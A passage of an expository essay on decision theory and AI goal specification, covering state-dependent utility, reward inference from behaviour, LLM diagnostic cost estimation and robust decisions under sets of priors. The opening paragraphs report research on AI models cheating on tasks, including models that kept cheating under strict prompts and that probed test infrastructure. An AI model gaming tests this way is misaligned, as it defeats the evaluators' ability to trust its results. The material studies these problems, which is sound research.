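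Developers also have to train a model to follow a written goal. If they do this by scoring its answers against the document, the score is another proxy objective, and the model may learn to score well without following the document. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate of cheating is encouraging, but nothing in Gray Swan's results links that rate to the Spec.

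The best measurement of how well written instructions prevent cheating comes from a much simpler text, a prompt. Kouremetis told the models to solve the tasks legitimately, and in the strictest version also listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under a stricter prompt. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure. Similarly, an agent whose objective lists more attributes can still exploit whatever the list omits. Training a model on a set of values might work better or worse than prompting it.

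A numerical loss and a written instruction can also fill gaps in each other. A hospital's ordering agent could use the nine-to-one cost ratio to decide how many units of blood to request, while following a written instruction not to cause shortages elsewhere and to report anything unusual. The ratio alone would allow the agent to take another hospital's reserve, and the instruction alone would not determine whether to order 3 units or 8. Someone still has to decide how likely a shortage elsewhere must be before the instruction overrides the order.

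## Can an agent's beliefs and values be told apart from its choices?

A designer could have an agent infer a goal from what people do instead of describing it in numbers or words. Every choice depends on both a belief and a value, and very different pairs can lead to exactly the same choices. This makes the goal difficult to infer, even though Savage's theorem seems to support the approach by deriving both a probability and a utility from choices.

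### Two physicians who always agree

In the earlier medical example, the physician should treat when the product of the prior odds of disease, the strength of the evidence, and the loss ratio exceeds 1. Suppose one physician has a prior of 1% (odds of 1 to 99) and thinks missing the disease is 99 times as bad as treating a healthy patient. Another has a prior of 50% and thinks the two errors are equally bad. The prior odds times the loss ratio is 1 for both.

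| | Prior 1%, cost ratio 99 | Prior 50%, cost ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat if the posterior exceeds | 1% | 50% |
| After a positive test | 8.3%, treat | 90%, treat |
| After a negative test | 0.1%, do not treat | 10%, do not treat |

They would also agree after any other test or series of tests, so someone who watched them for years could not tell which was which.

An observer who only wants to predict the physicians' next decision doesn't need to separate their beliefs from their values. The difference matters when a prior or cost ratio changes, or when someone else wants to use one. Suppose a new study convinces both physicians that 10% of such patients have the disease. The one with a cost ratio of 99 will now treat without a test, and the other will not. Similarly, a hospital with a cost ratio of 9 that borrows a physician's prior should treat after a positive test if that prior is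 50%, but not if it is 1%.

### Bets in dollars and bets in yen

Savage dealt with this problem by assuming that a prize is equally valuable in every state. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane gave an example in 1990 where this assumption leads to two different sets of probabilities for the same person. There are three states, each with its own exchange rate between dollars and yen. The person is indifferent among three tickets, each of which pays $1 in a different state. If a dollar is worth the same in every state, the person must think the states are equally likely.

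But $1 buys 100 yen in one state, 125 in another and 150 in the third. The person is therefore also indifferent among tickets that pay 100 yen in the first state, 125 in the second and 150 in the third. If a yen is worth the same in every state, and twice as many yen are worth twice as much, then

100p₁ = 125p₂ = 150p₃

and the probabilities have to be in the ratio 15 to 12 to 10.

| Yen per dollar | Probability from dollar bets | Probability from yen bets |
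|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/3 (33.3%) | 15/37 (40.5%) |
| 125 | 1/3 (33.3%) | 12/37 (32.4%) |
| 150 | 1/3 (33.3%) | 10/37 (27.0%) |

Both sets of probabilities describe the same preferences, and those preferences satisfy Savage's axioms in either currency. But an importer who will buy protection if this person's probability for the first state is above 35% would buy it using the probability from the yen bets and not using the one from the dollar bets. The person's own decisions are the same in both currencies, although the currency can change the decisions made by a rule that guards against the worst case.

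Nothing depends on there being two currencies. Suppose a probability p and a utility u fit someone's choices, and let q be any other probability that gives zero to the same states as p. Multiply the utility in each state by p(s)/q(s). For every act f, which gives the consequence f(s) in state s,

Σ q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(f(s)) = Σ p(s) × u(f(s))

Every act has the same expected utility under q and the rescaled utilities as under p and u, so the two pairs fit the choices equally well. A utility that varies with the state in this way is called *state-dependent*. More data can't distinguish the pairs, because updating multiplies p(s) and q(s) by the same likelihood, and the correction p(s)/q(s) still cancels the difference between them.

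Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, gives a version of this proof and concludes that nobody can test whether Savage's probabilities are a person's real beliefs. Savage's axioms require the person to rank prizes in the same order in every state, but rescaling preserves that order and changes only how much the differences between prizes matter.

The assumption of constant value is least plausible when the state affects the person directly, as with life insurance, health insurance or insurance on heirlooms. Suppose someone is indifferent between a ticket that pays their family $1,000 if they die this year and a ticket that pays $20 if they survive. If they value a dollar equally in both cases, they think they have a 2.0% chance of dying. If they care half as much about a dollar their family receives after their death, they think the chance is 3.8%, and if they care twice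 as much, 1.0%.

Choices may not even show which events a person considers impossible. Karni and Schmeidler (1980) point out in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* that someone can be indifferent to everything that happens in a state either because they think the state is impossible or because they don't care about the outcomes in it. For example, a person who refuses free life insurance may be certain of surviving, or may not care what happens to money after they die.

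### Rubin's weights

In 1987 the statistician Herman Rubin tried to find axioms of rational choice weak enough to allow consistent behaviour that was not Bayesian. According to *Rationality in Rubin's Sense* (Wechsler, 1991), Rubin "failed", because agents who follow his axioms still maximise a utility that combines their utilities in the separate states. But the axioms do not split that utility into a prior and a loss function.

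Rubin starts from the options an agent would choose from any given set, and lets it randomise between them. One axiom requires the agent to be able to choose from any set of up to three options. Another says, roughly, that removing options the agent did not choose should not change what it chooses. A third, which Rubin calls "nature isn't against you", requires an agent that will face one of several problems at random to choose independently in each. With two technical axioms, these give the agent a utility Uᵢ for each known state i, with an arbitrary zero and unit. A sixth axiom, equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle (if one act is better than another whether or not an event happens, it is better overall), then covers the case where the state is unknown. With finitely many states, the overall utility is

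U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …

The weights are positive or zero but need not add up to 1. Even if the agent has a prior, each weight is a probability multiplied by an arbitrary unit for that state. For the physician with the 1% prior, the weight is 0.01 × 99 = 0.99 on missing a disease and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 on treating a healthy patient. For the other physician, both weights are 0.5. The ratio is 1 in both cases, and only the ratio affects the decision.

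Rubin compared an agent facing several possible states to a group of people. In the earlier example, the units of the patients' and hospital managers' utilities were arbitrary, so their choices could not show how much weight each group should get. Similarly, an agent's choices within each state do not show how to compare a gain in one state with a gain in another.

This result means that a designer building an agent for a single decision needs only the weights, and does not have to settle how much of each comes from the prior and how much from the loss. The designer does have to separate the two if the agent will use the same losses with a new prior, or the same prior for a different task. Rubin did not object to adding an axiom that separates them, but his own axioms do not require it.

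### What would separate them?

The simplest remedy is to keep Savage's assumption and choose prizes for which it is reasonable. A small sum of money is probably worth about the same to a physician whether or not a stranger turns out to be ill. Frank Ramsey, who derived probabilities from choices before Savage, relied on an event that the person does not care about in itself. If the person is also indifferent between "a car if it happens, a holiday if not" and the reverse, the event should have a probability of 1/2. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) shows that a probability of 1/3 fits the same indifference if prizes matter twice as much when the event happens. Ramsey's method therefore needs much the same assumption as Savage's.

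Another remedy adds hypothetical choices. Karni and Schmeidler imagine a football fan who would go to the stadium if the forecast chance of rain were below 10%, watch at home if it were higher, and be indifferent at exactly 10%. For this fan, getting wet must be 9 times as bad as missing a dry game at the stadium. This ratio of losses can be calculated because the forecast supplies the probability. If the fan now goes to the stadium without seeing a forecast, the fan's own probability of rain must be below 10%. A richer set of real choices would narrow that probability further.

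This approach assumes that people can predict what they would choose if they held other beliefs, and that their utilities would stay the same. Karni and Schmeidler's full theory also requires stranger comparisons, such as whether the fan would rather be at the stadium in the rain or at home in the sun. Karni and Schmeidler admit that it is hard to imagine anyone facing that choice, but they defend it as conceivable. A later version, published by Karni, Schmeidler and Vind in 1983, requires hypothetical choices under only one stated set of probabilities, which is closer to the question about the forecast.

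Real choices can also separate beliefs from values when people can influence the event. In Karni's 2008 theory, a patient can diet to reduce the risk of a heart attack and can also buy insurance that pays out after one. Suppose that when the insurance pays $50,000, the patient no longer cares whether a free and effortless change of diet lowers the risk. A heart attack with $50,000 must then be as good for this patient as no heart attack with nothing. Suppose the patient is also indifferent when the payments are $52,000 after a heart attack and $1,000 otherwise. The extra $2,000 after a heart attack is then worth as much to the patient as the extra $1,000 without one.

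The analyst now has a common unit for the two states. Suppose the patient is indifferent between an extra $2,000 after a heart attack and an extra $111 without one. If utility is proportional to money over these small sums, the odds of a heart attack are about 0.111 to 1, a probability of 10%. An analyst who assumed that a dollar was equally valuable in both states would have got 5.3%.

Baccelli's account shows why influence over the event helps. Suppose one description of the patient's choices has a 20% risk without the diet and 10% with it. A rival description would multiply the probability of a heart attack by some number a and the probability of no heart attack by b, and divide the utilities by the same numbers. Probabilities have to add up to 1 with and without the diet:

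0.2a + 0.8b = 1

0.1a + 0.9b = 1

The only solution is a = b = 1, so there is no rival. If the patient could not affect the risk, there would be only one equation, with infinitely many solutions.

Karni must assume that some payment makes up for the bad outcome, which may not be true of death, and that the value of extra money after a heart attack does not depend on whether the patient dieted. Baccelli explicitly makes a similar assumption, that utilities may depend on the state but not on the state and the act together. Without it, a and b could differ between the two equations and the problem would return. The method also can't reveal beliefs about tomorrow's weather, because nobody can influence the weather.

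The extra equations can also come from agents that have no influence over events. Baccelli shows that some agents that do not maximise expected utility, such as one that judges each option by whichever of several priors is worst for it, also use different probabilities for different options. Their choices can sometimes identify the whole set of priors, though that set may reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as the agent's beliefs. For an ordinary Bayesian agent with no influence over events, choices can't identify the prior at all, which is awkward for anyone who regards that agent as the model of rationality.

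One can also ask people what they believe instead of relying only on their choices. Baccelli attributes this position to the decision theorist Robert Nau. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the theory of subjective probability, thought that people necessarily know their own priors. Rubin was less confident in people's self-knowledge, and thought that working out even one's exact utility in a known state might require an infinitely fast computer.

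Asking assumes that people report their beliefs honestly and accurately, and paying them for accuracy doesn't fully guarantee this. The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty treats a penalty as equally bad whether or not the event happens. If it is r times as bad when the event happens, an expert who believes the probability is p does best by reporting

pr / (pr + 1 − p)

With p = 70% and r = 2, that is 82%. The payment is itself a bet, so it has the same problem as the bets it was meant to replace. r is probably near 1 for most experts and questions, and the studies of overconfidence described earlier suggest errors of judgement are a bigger worry.

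### Agents that make mistakes

Everything so far assumes that the agent chooses well given its beliefs and values, so its choices at least reveal which acts it prefers. If the agent may make mistakes, its choices do not reveal even these preferences.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a *reward function*, which specifies what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

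Suppose someone always takes the stairs and never the lift. There are at least three explanations:

- They want to take the stairs and do what they want.
- They want to take the lift and always do the opposite of what they want.
- They want nothing in particular and take the stairs regardless.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the last two, contrived as they seem, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. Each of the three explanations above adds only a short instruction to that description, such as "reward whatever the person does", so all three are among the simplest possible. A realistic account, which separates the person's goals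 from their biases, is longer.

Simplicity also can't rule out the opposite of a realistic account. If the sign of the reward is reversed and the planner pursues the reverse of the reward it is given, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. An agent that adopted this reversed account would work against everything the person wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann call these results only semi-formal because program length depends on the programming language, as it did for Solomonoff's prior. One could design a language in which the realistic account was the shortest, but the designer would have to build that answer into the language.

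More observation does not help, because the proof holds even for an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. The observer has to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. People clearly make such assumptions about each other, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

A weak assumption, such as that people usually do not act against their own goals, is enough to exclude the reversed account. Ordinary biases are harder cases. In the earlier example of the standard gamble, a patient's answer of 0.69 could mean a utility of 0.69, or a utility of 0.5 inflated by loss aversion. From the same answer, an analyst who considers loss aversion a mistake will record 0.5, and one who thinks it is part of what the patient cares about may record 0.69.

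Many programs that learn rewards from behaviour are designed on the assumption that people choose better actions more often and that their errors are random. This works badly when the errors are systematic. Suppose someone wants to save but spends their whole salary every month. The program will treat a few such months as errors, but after several years it will infer that the person prefers spending. Some researchers instead estimate a particular bias, such as impatience, along with the preferences, but they have to decide in advance which biases to look for.

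### Inferring a forecaster's losses

Economists have a similar problem with forecasts. If a ministry's revenue forecasts are usually too low, its staff may be bad at forecasting, or they may think that a shortfall is worse than a surplus. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found that the usual tests of whether forecasters are rational can hardly distinguish these explanations. Even a small asymmetry in the loss can make a rational forecaster fail these tests.

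*Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (2005) assumes that the forecasts are rational and works out which loss function would make them so. The analyst chooses a family of loss functions with adjustable parameters and doesn't need to see the forecaster's model. For example, if the hospital that orders blood has a cost ratio of k, its best order is the k/(1 + k) quantile of demand, so if its orders turn out to be large enough in 90% of weeks, the implied k is 9.

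Any single percentage fits some value of k, so the analyst can't use it to test whether the hospital is rational. The analyst can test this by dividing the weeks according to something the hospital knew when it ordered, such as whether a holiday was coming. A rational hospital with k = 9 should cover its needs in 90% of holiday weeks and 90% of other weeks. If it does so in 97% of holiday weeks and 80% of the others, no single k fits, and the analyst can reject the hypothesis that the hospital forecasts rationally and has the same loss function every week. The forecasts could still be rational, because the hospital may consider shortages worse during holidays.

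Without data on beliefs, the method assumes that the forecaster's probabilities match the actual frequencies. Overconfidence therefore distorts the estimated loss. Suppose the hospital's need is normally distributed, its cost ratio is 9, and the hospital believes the standard deviation is half the true value. It will order what it thinks is the 90% quantile, but this will cover the need in only 74% of weeks. The analyst will infer a cost ratio of 2.8 and conclude that the hospital cares much less about shortages than it does.

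### Inferring language models' losses from their diagnoses

An analyst can ask a language model for a probability and a decision in separate conversations, as often as needed. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this for four medical tasks: diagnosing structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in young children. They tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025 and well behind current models.

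For each patient, a model gave the probability of the disease in one conversation. In another it said whether it could make a decision and, if so, whether the patient had the disease. Yamin and colleagues counted "cannot decide" as deferring. They then looked for the costs of a false positive, a false negative and a deferral that best explained the decisions. If these costs are 1, 9 and 0.3, for example, and the probability of disease is p, the expected losses are

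- 1 − p for diagnosing the disease,
- 9p for ruling it out,
- 0.3 for deferring.

The model should diagnose the disease when p is above 70%, rule it out when p is below 3.3%, and defer in between. Real decisions do not follow such thresholds perfectly, so the researchers assumed that an action becomes less likely as its expected loss rises:

P(action) ∝ e^(−expected loss)

They chose the losses that made the observed decisions most probable. Only the ratios between the losses are meaningful, because their overall scale depends on how random the decisions are.

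The consistency score is the percentage of decisions that match the best action, given the model's probabilities and a set of costs. The researchers also asked each model to state its own costs, in general and for particular patients.

| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the patient | Costs estimated from decisions | Re-estimated, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
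| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The stated costs describe the decisions poorly. Every model overstated how much more heavily its decisions weighted false negatives than false positives. The comparison somewhat favours the estimated costs, since the researchers seem to have fitted and scored them on the same decisions, but fitting three numbers can't explain a gap as large as GPT-5's with minimal reasoning. Llama's gap is small, mainly because no set of costs described its decisions well.

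A model can score highly without making careful trade-offs. In some tasks the models deferred almost every time, and a deferral cost near zero explains that behaviour whatever the other costs are. This may be why GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 98.6% on the diabetes task with the estimated costs but 0% with the costs it stated.

The last column is also surprising, because a model that already held a probability and acted on it would learn nothing from seeing that number in the prompt. Yet seeing it made the models more decisive, and the estimated cost of deferring rose. Supplying the correct probability had a similar effect. Yamin and colleagues tried to predict how much the correct probability would improve decisions, using a calculation that changed the beliefs but kept the estimated costs fixed. The predictions had a slightly negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26),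 but the correlation was 0.75 when the costs were also allowed to change. So the costs estimated under one prompt may not apply under another, even when the second prompt adds only a probability.

Telling the models which costs to use partly worked. The estimated ratios usually moved in the requested direction, but sometimes too little or too far. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning, in 25% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and most often for DeepSeek-R1. The improvement expected if the models had fully adopted the requested costs had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement. Using the costs estimated after the prompt raised the correlation to 0.91, but those costs were estimated from the same decisions whose results they were used to predict.

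All these estimates depend on the models' stated probabilities. In a simple choice between diagnosing a disease and ruling it out, a model that states half the odds it acts on will seem to have twice its real cost ratio. When Yamin and colleagues checked for random errors, noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%, and averaging five answers per patient changed it by less than 2%. Neither check would detect a model that always understated the odds by the same factor. They also tested whether the patient's true condition helped to predict the decision once the stated probability was known. That test can reveal information missing from the stated probability, but a consistently distorted probability loses no information, so it could pass.

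There is some direct evidence that the models' stated beliefs depend on the losses. The researchers added the costs of errors to the question about probability. These costs should not affect the answer, but the answers typically moved by 11 to 22 percentage points, compared with 9 to 11 points when the original question was repeated. The effect was small for GPT-5 and clearer for Llama and DeepSeek-R1.

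A hospital that wants decisions at a cost ratio of 9 can ask a model for the probability without mentioning costs, check the model's probabilities against the outcomes of past cases, and apply the 10% threshold itself. The model then supplies only the probability, and the hospital chooses the loss function instead of relying on the model to adopt it.

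## How should an agent decide when its prior and loss are only partly known?

To apply its own cost ratio to a patient's probability of disease, a hospital needs a single value for each, but elicitation often produces a range. The hospital should first check whether every value in the range leads to the same decision, in which case the range doesn't matter.

### Does the uncertainty change the decision?

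After a positive result on the medical test described earlier, the physician should treat if the prior odds times 9 times the cost ratio exceeds 1. Suppose the prior is somewhere between 1% and 5%, and the cost ratio is between 5 and 20. The product rises with both inputs, so it is enough to check the extremes:

| Prior | Cost ratio 5 | Cost ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.45, do not treat | 1.82, treat |
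| 5% | 2.37, treat | 9.47, treat |

Three of the four combinations favour treatment, but this doesn't settle the decision, because the ranges don't show how likely each combination is. This check, which statisticians call *sensitivity analysis*, also helps the physician choose what to ask next. If further questions raise the lower limit of the prior to 3%, the smallest product becomes 1.39, and the physician should treat. Raising the lower limit of the cost ratio to 12 instead also favours treatment, because the smallest product becomes 1.09. Narrowing only one range can't rule out treatment. Even if the prior is exactly 1%, any cost ratio above 11 favours treating, and even if the cost ratio is exactly 5, any prior above 2.2% does.

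The *value of information* is the expected loss of the best act now, minus the average expected loss if the agent learns the answer to a question before acting. Suppose the prior is 1%, the cost ratio is equally likely to be 5 or 20, and a needless treatment has a loss of 1. Treating has an expected loss of 0.92. Not treating has an expected loss of 0.42 if the ratio is 5 and 1.67 if it is 20, or 1.04 on average, so a physician who can't ask for the ratio should treat. If the physician can ask, they will withhold treatment at a ratio of 5 and treat at 20, for an average loss of 0.67. The answer therefore reduces the expected loss per patient by 0.25, a quarter of the loss from a needless treatment. If the prior is 5%, the physician should treat at either ratio, so the answer is worth nothing.

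### Sets of priors

An agent that can't narrow the range can keep a set of priors. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) defines an *imprecise belief* as a closed convex set of distributions, so a set that contains priors of 1% and 5% also contains every prior between them. The agent updates each prior separately with Bayes' rule. After one positive test, the range of 1% to 5% becomes 8% to 32%, and after three it becomes 88% to 97%.

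An agent can't learn from evidence if its set of priors is too wide. A set that contains every probability strictly between 0 and 1 will still contain them all after any number of tests, because some of the priors started low enough to outweigh the evidence.

A *contamination class* allows for a limited error in an elicited prior π₀. It contains every distribution of the form

(1 − ε)π₀ + εq

where q can be any distribution at all and ε is the share of the prior that the analyst doesn't trust. In the earlier example of a late delivery, a normal prior gave a 0.04% chance of a delay of more than 50 days, and the buyer needed a backup supply if the chance exceeded 1%. With ε = 5%, the chance could be anywhere from 0.04% to 5.04%, so the decision is open. The buyer can safely do without a backup only if ε is below about 1%.

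Some sets come from gaps in the data. Suppose 60 of 100 patients recover, 20 do not, and 20 drop out of the study. The recovery rate among the 100 is between 60% and 80%, and a larger study with the same share of dropouts would leave the same gap. Economists call this *partial identification*. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that researchers too often close such gaps by choosing the simplest theory that fits, although nobody has shown that this leads to good decisions. He would rather report the bounds and choose a policy without accepting any one theory.

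One objection to sets is that their limits have to be as precise as the single number they replace. At a cost ratio of 9, the physician should treat if the prior is above 1.2%. A set that starts at 1.3% therefore settles the decision in favor of treatment, while one that starts at 1% leaves it open, and few experts could say which lower limit is right.

### Choosing with a set of priors

Suppose the cost ratio is 3 and the prior is between 1% and 5%. The *regret* of an act is its expected loss minus that of the best act under the same prior.

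| Act | Expected loss, prior 1% | Expected loss, prior 5% | Worst expected loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.92 | 0.68 | **0.92** | 0.67 |
| Do not treat | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.96 | **0.29** |

Under the *worst-case* rule, the agent picks the act whose highest expected loss is lowest, so the physician treats. Under *minimax regret*, the agent picks the act whose highest regret is lowest, so the physician does not treat. Under *unanimity*, the agent prefers one act to another only if the first is at least as good under every prior in the set, which leaves treating and not treating unranked.

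Under the worst-case rule, the physician treats because the worst-case expected loss is 0.92 with treatment and 0.96 without it. The rule doesn't take into account how much worse treatment is if the prior is 1%. It can also make an agent abandon its own plans. If the cost ratio is 2.5, then before the test, the worst-case expected loss is 0.11 for treating only after a positive result and 0.125 for never treating, so the physician plans to treat after a positive result. Once the result is positive, the worst-case expected loss is 0.92 for treating and 0.80 for not treating, so the physician doesn't treat. The decision changes because the worst prior for the plan was 5%, but the worst prior for treating after a positive result is 1%. A physician with a single prior would never reverse a plan in this way.

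Minimax regret, which Savage proposed, appeals to people unwilling to commit to a prior, and it sometimes leads to simple advice. *Decision-Making Under Complete Uncertainty* (2025) considers a shopper choosing among products with equal numbers of ratings. Picking the product with the highest average rating is close to optimal, because no other strategy's worst-case regret shrinks at a faster rate as ratings accumulate.

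The main objection to minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose a company consults two experts about suppliers, and their priors give these expected losses in thousands of dollars:

| Supplier | First expert's prior | Second expert's prior | Worst regret without C | Worst regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 4 | **4** |
| B | 1 | 5 | **3** | 5 |
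| C | 9 | 0 | | 8 |

The company should choose B if only A and B are available. If C also makes an offer, the company should switch to A, because B looks worse compared with C under the second expert's prior.

Both rules can also lead an agent to randomise. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) finds that the minimax-regret policy randomises when neither treatment nor control is better across the whole set. In the example with a cost ratio of 3, treating a random 30% of patients who test positive lowers the worst regret from 0.29 to 0.20. The worst-case rule would treat 75% of them, which gives an expected loss of 0.75 whatever the prior. A health service might accept randomising because it spreads the risk over many patients, but it would be hard to justify to an individual patient.

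Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, apply both unanimity and the worst-case rule to the same set of priors. Unanimity identifies the choices that a decision-maker could convince any reasonable person to accept. The worst-case rule settles the remaining choices, which the decision-maker can't be convinced are wrong. They compare this to the law, where a criminal court convicts only when the prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but a civil court has to rule for one side even when the case is close.

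The argument for leaving options unranked is that admitting ignorance is more honest than inventing a preference. But the agent still has to act, and arbitrary choices between unranked options can leave it worse off. For example, a company could switch from supplier A to supplier B, then pay a $500 fee to switch back. Unanimity permits both steps because each looks better under one expert's prior, but the company ends up with its original supplier and $500 less. It can prevent this by keeping its current supplier unless another is better under both priors. However, a default like this has a large influence on decisions. If a physician's default is not to treat and the cost ratio is 9, the patient in the example goes untreated, even though the worst regret is 2.2 for not treating and only 0.17 for treating.

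### Priors and losses that belong together

The sensitivity analysis allowed any prior in its range to be paired with any cost ratio. But suppose the ranges came from two physicians, one with a prior of 1% and a cost ratio of 20, and the other with a prior of 5% and a cost ratio of 5. Both would treat. Treatment is the worse choice only with a prior of 1% and a cost ratio of 5, a combination neither physician holds. It is therefore better to keep a set of probability–utility pairs than two separate ranges.

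Averaging priors and cost ratios separately can even reverse a decision that everyone agrees on. A physician with a prior of 1% and a cost ratio of 10 would not treat, and neither would one with a prior of 5% and a cost ratio of 2. Their average prior is 3% and their average cost ratio is 6, which gives a product of 1.67 and a recommendation to treat.

An analyst can't always discover such a set from someone's choices between two options at a time. Suppose one physician thinks the probability of disease is either exactly 25% or exactly 75%, and another thinks it could be anything from 25% to 75%. The cost ratio is 1, and referring the patient to a specialist has a loss of 0.4. Expected loss is linear in the probability, so an act that beats another at both 25% and 75% also beats it everywhere in between. The two physicians therefore agree on every pairwise comparison.

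The two physicians can choose differently when all three options are available. Referral is the best option only for probabilities between 40% and 60%. If each physician is willing to choose any act that is best under some probability in their set, the physician with the full range may refer the patient, but the one with only two probabilities never will.

### The currency can change a cautious decision

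A currency can be worth more in one state than in another, which is why the earlier bets in dollars and yen implied different probabilities. In *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2011) show that this variation in value can change the decision of someone who minimises the greatest possible loss. Suppose an agent will pay its loss in either francs or marks, and a mark is worth 0.5 francs in state 1 and 2 francs in state 2.

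| Action | Francs, state 1 | Francs, state 2 | Marks, state 1 | Marks, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The maximum loss is smaller for b when measured in francs and smaller for a when measured in marks, even though the amounts are equivalent in every state. The minimax regret choice reverses in the same way.

A Bayesian who gives each state a probability of 50% in both currencies makes the same mistake, but can correct it. If 50% is right for losses in francs, the agent should multiply each state's probability by the value of a mark in francs in that state and rescale, which gives 20% and 80% for losses in marks. Action b then has an expected loss of 0.8 marks and action a has 1, so b is best in both currencies. A minimax agent has no probabilities to adjust, so it would have to know which currency, if either, has the same value in every state.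 Schervish and colleagues leave open how it could find out.

The currency used to measure losses doesn't affect a Bayesian's decision if the exchange rate is uncorrelated with those losses. It shouldn't affect a physician's decision about one patient, since the patient's illness doesn't move the exchange rate. It can affect a central bank's response to a currency crisis, because the bank's losses are correlated with the exchange rate.

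### How the loss selects the worst-case prior

The worst-case rule seems to avoid choosing a prior, but it selects one indirectly. For any distribution, consider the expected loss of the best act. If the posterior probability of disease is q and the cost ratio is k, this is the smaller of 1 − q and kq. It is highest where the two are equal, at q = 1/(1 + k), which is also the treatment threshold. If that value lies outside the physician's set, the worst case is the nearest end of the set. For the set from 8.3% to 32.1%, the results are:

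| Cost ratio | Worst-case posterior |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32.1% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 8.3% |

In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) call the expected loss of the best act a *generalised entropy*. They prove that, under broad conditions, an act that minimises the worst-case expected loss is a Bayes act for the distribution with the highest generalised entropy. An agent that follows the worst-case rule therefore acts like a Bayesian whose prior depends on the loss function.

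The maximum entropy rule described earlier is the special case for the logarithmic score. In the earlier example, a delivery could be 0, 1 or 2 days late, with an average delay of half a day. The worst-case distribution is different for each loss:

| Loss | 0 days late | 1 day late | 2 days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | 61.6% | 26.8% | 11.6% |
| Brier score | 58.3% | 33.3% | 8.3% |
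| 0–1 loss | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Announcing the first row protects a forecaster who will be scored logarithmically because its penalties, 0.48, 1.32 and 2.15, rise by the same amount for each day of delay. The expected penalty therefore depends only on the average delay, and is 0.90 for every distribution that fits. If the first row is the true distribution, any other forecast has a higher expected penalty, so no forecast has a lower worst-case expected penalty.

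Someone who has to guess the exact delay, and loses 1 for a wrong guess, should use the last row instead. But knowing the worst-case distribution is not always enough to find the right act. Under the last row, "0 days" and "1 day" are equally good guesses. A guess of 0 days is wrong at most half the time under any distribution with the right average, but a guess of 1 day is always wrong if 75% of deliveries are on time and 25% are two days late.

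The worst-case distribution can also be a poor prior for other purposes. In the last row, it assigns zero probability to a two-day delay, and no later evidence could raise that probability. Grünwald and Dawid neither recommend nor reject the worst-case approach. They warn that the known conflict between maximum entropy and Bayesian updating also applies to their generalization of maximum entropy.

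### Averaging over possible losses

When the loss function is uncertain, an agent can weight each candidate by its probability and average them, but the resulting decision can depend on the unit of loss. The physician with a posterior of 8.3% should treat if a missed case is more than 11 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Suppose this ratio is equally likely to be 5 or 20. If the loss from an unnecessary treatment is set to 1, the average loss from a missed case is 12.5, so the physician should treat. If the loss from a missed case is set to 1 instead, the average loss from an unnecessary treatment is 0.125, which gives a ratio of 8, so the physician should not treat.

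If the loss from a needless treatment is fixed at 1, the loss from a missed disease is 5 under one candidate and 20 under the other. The average is 12.5, so the physician should treat. If the loss from a missed disease is fixed at 1 instead, the loss from a needless treatment is 0.2 or 0.05. The average is 0.125, which makes a missed disease 8 times as bad as a needless treatment, so the physician should not treat. Each candidate ranks the acts the same way on either scale, but averaging the candidates requires deciding how a unit of loss under one compares with a unit under the other. The patients and hospital managers in the earlier example had the same problem when they added up their utilities. The value of information calculated above also depends on this choice, because the calculation fixed the loss from a needless treatment at 1.

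### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent should treat the reward function it receives as evidence about what the designer wants. A designer usually has particular situations in mind and checks that the reward works there. They therefore assume that

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × V)

where V is the true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The agent combines this with a prior over true rewards, using Bayes' rule.

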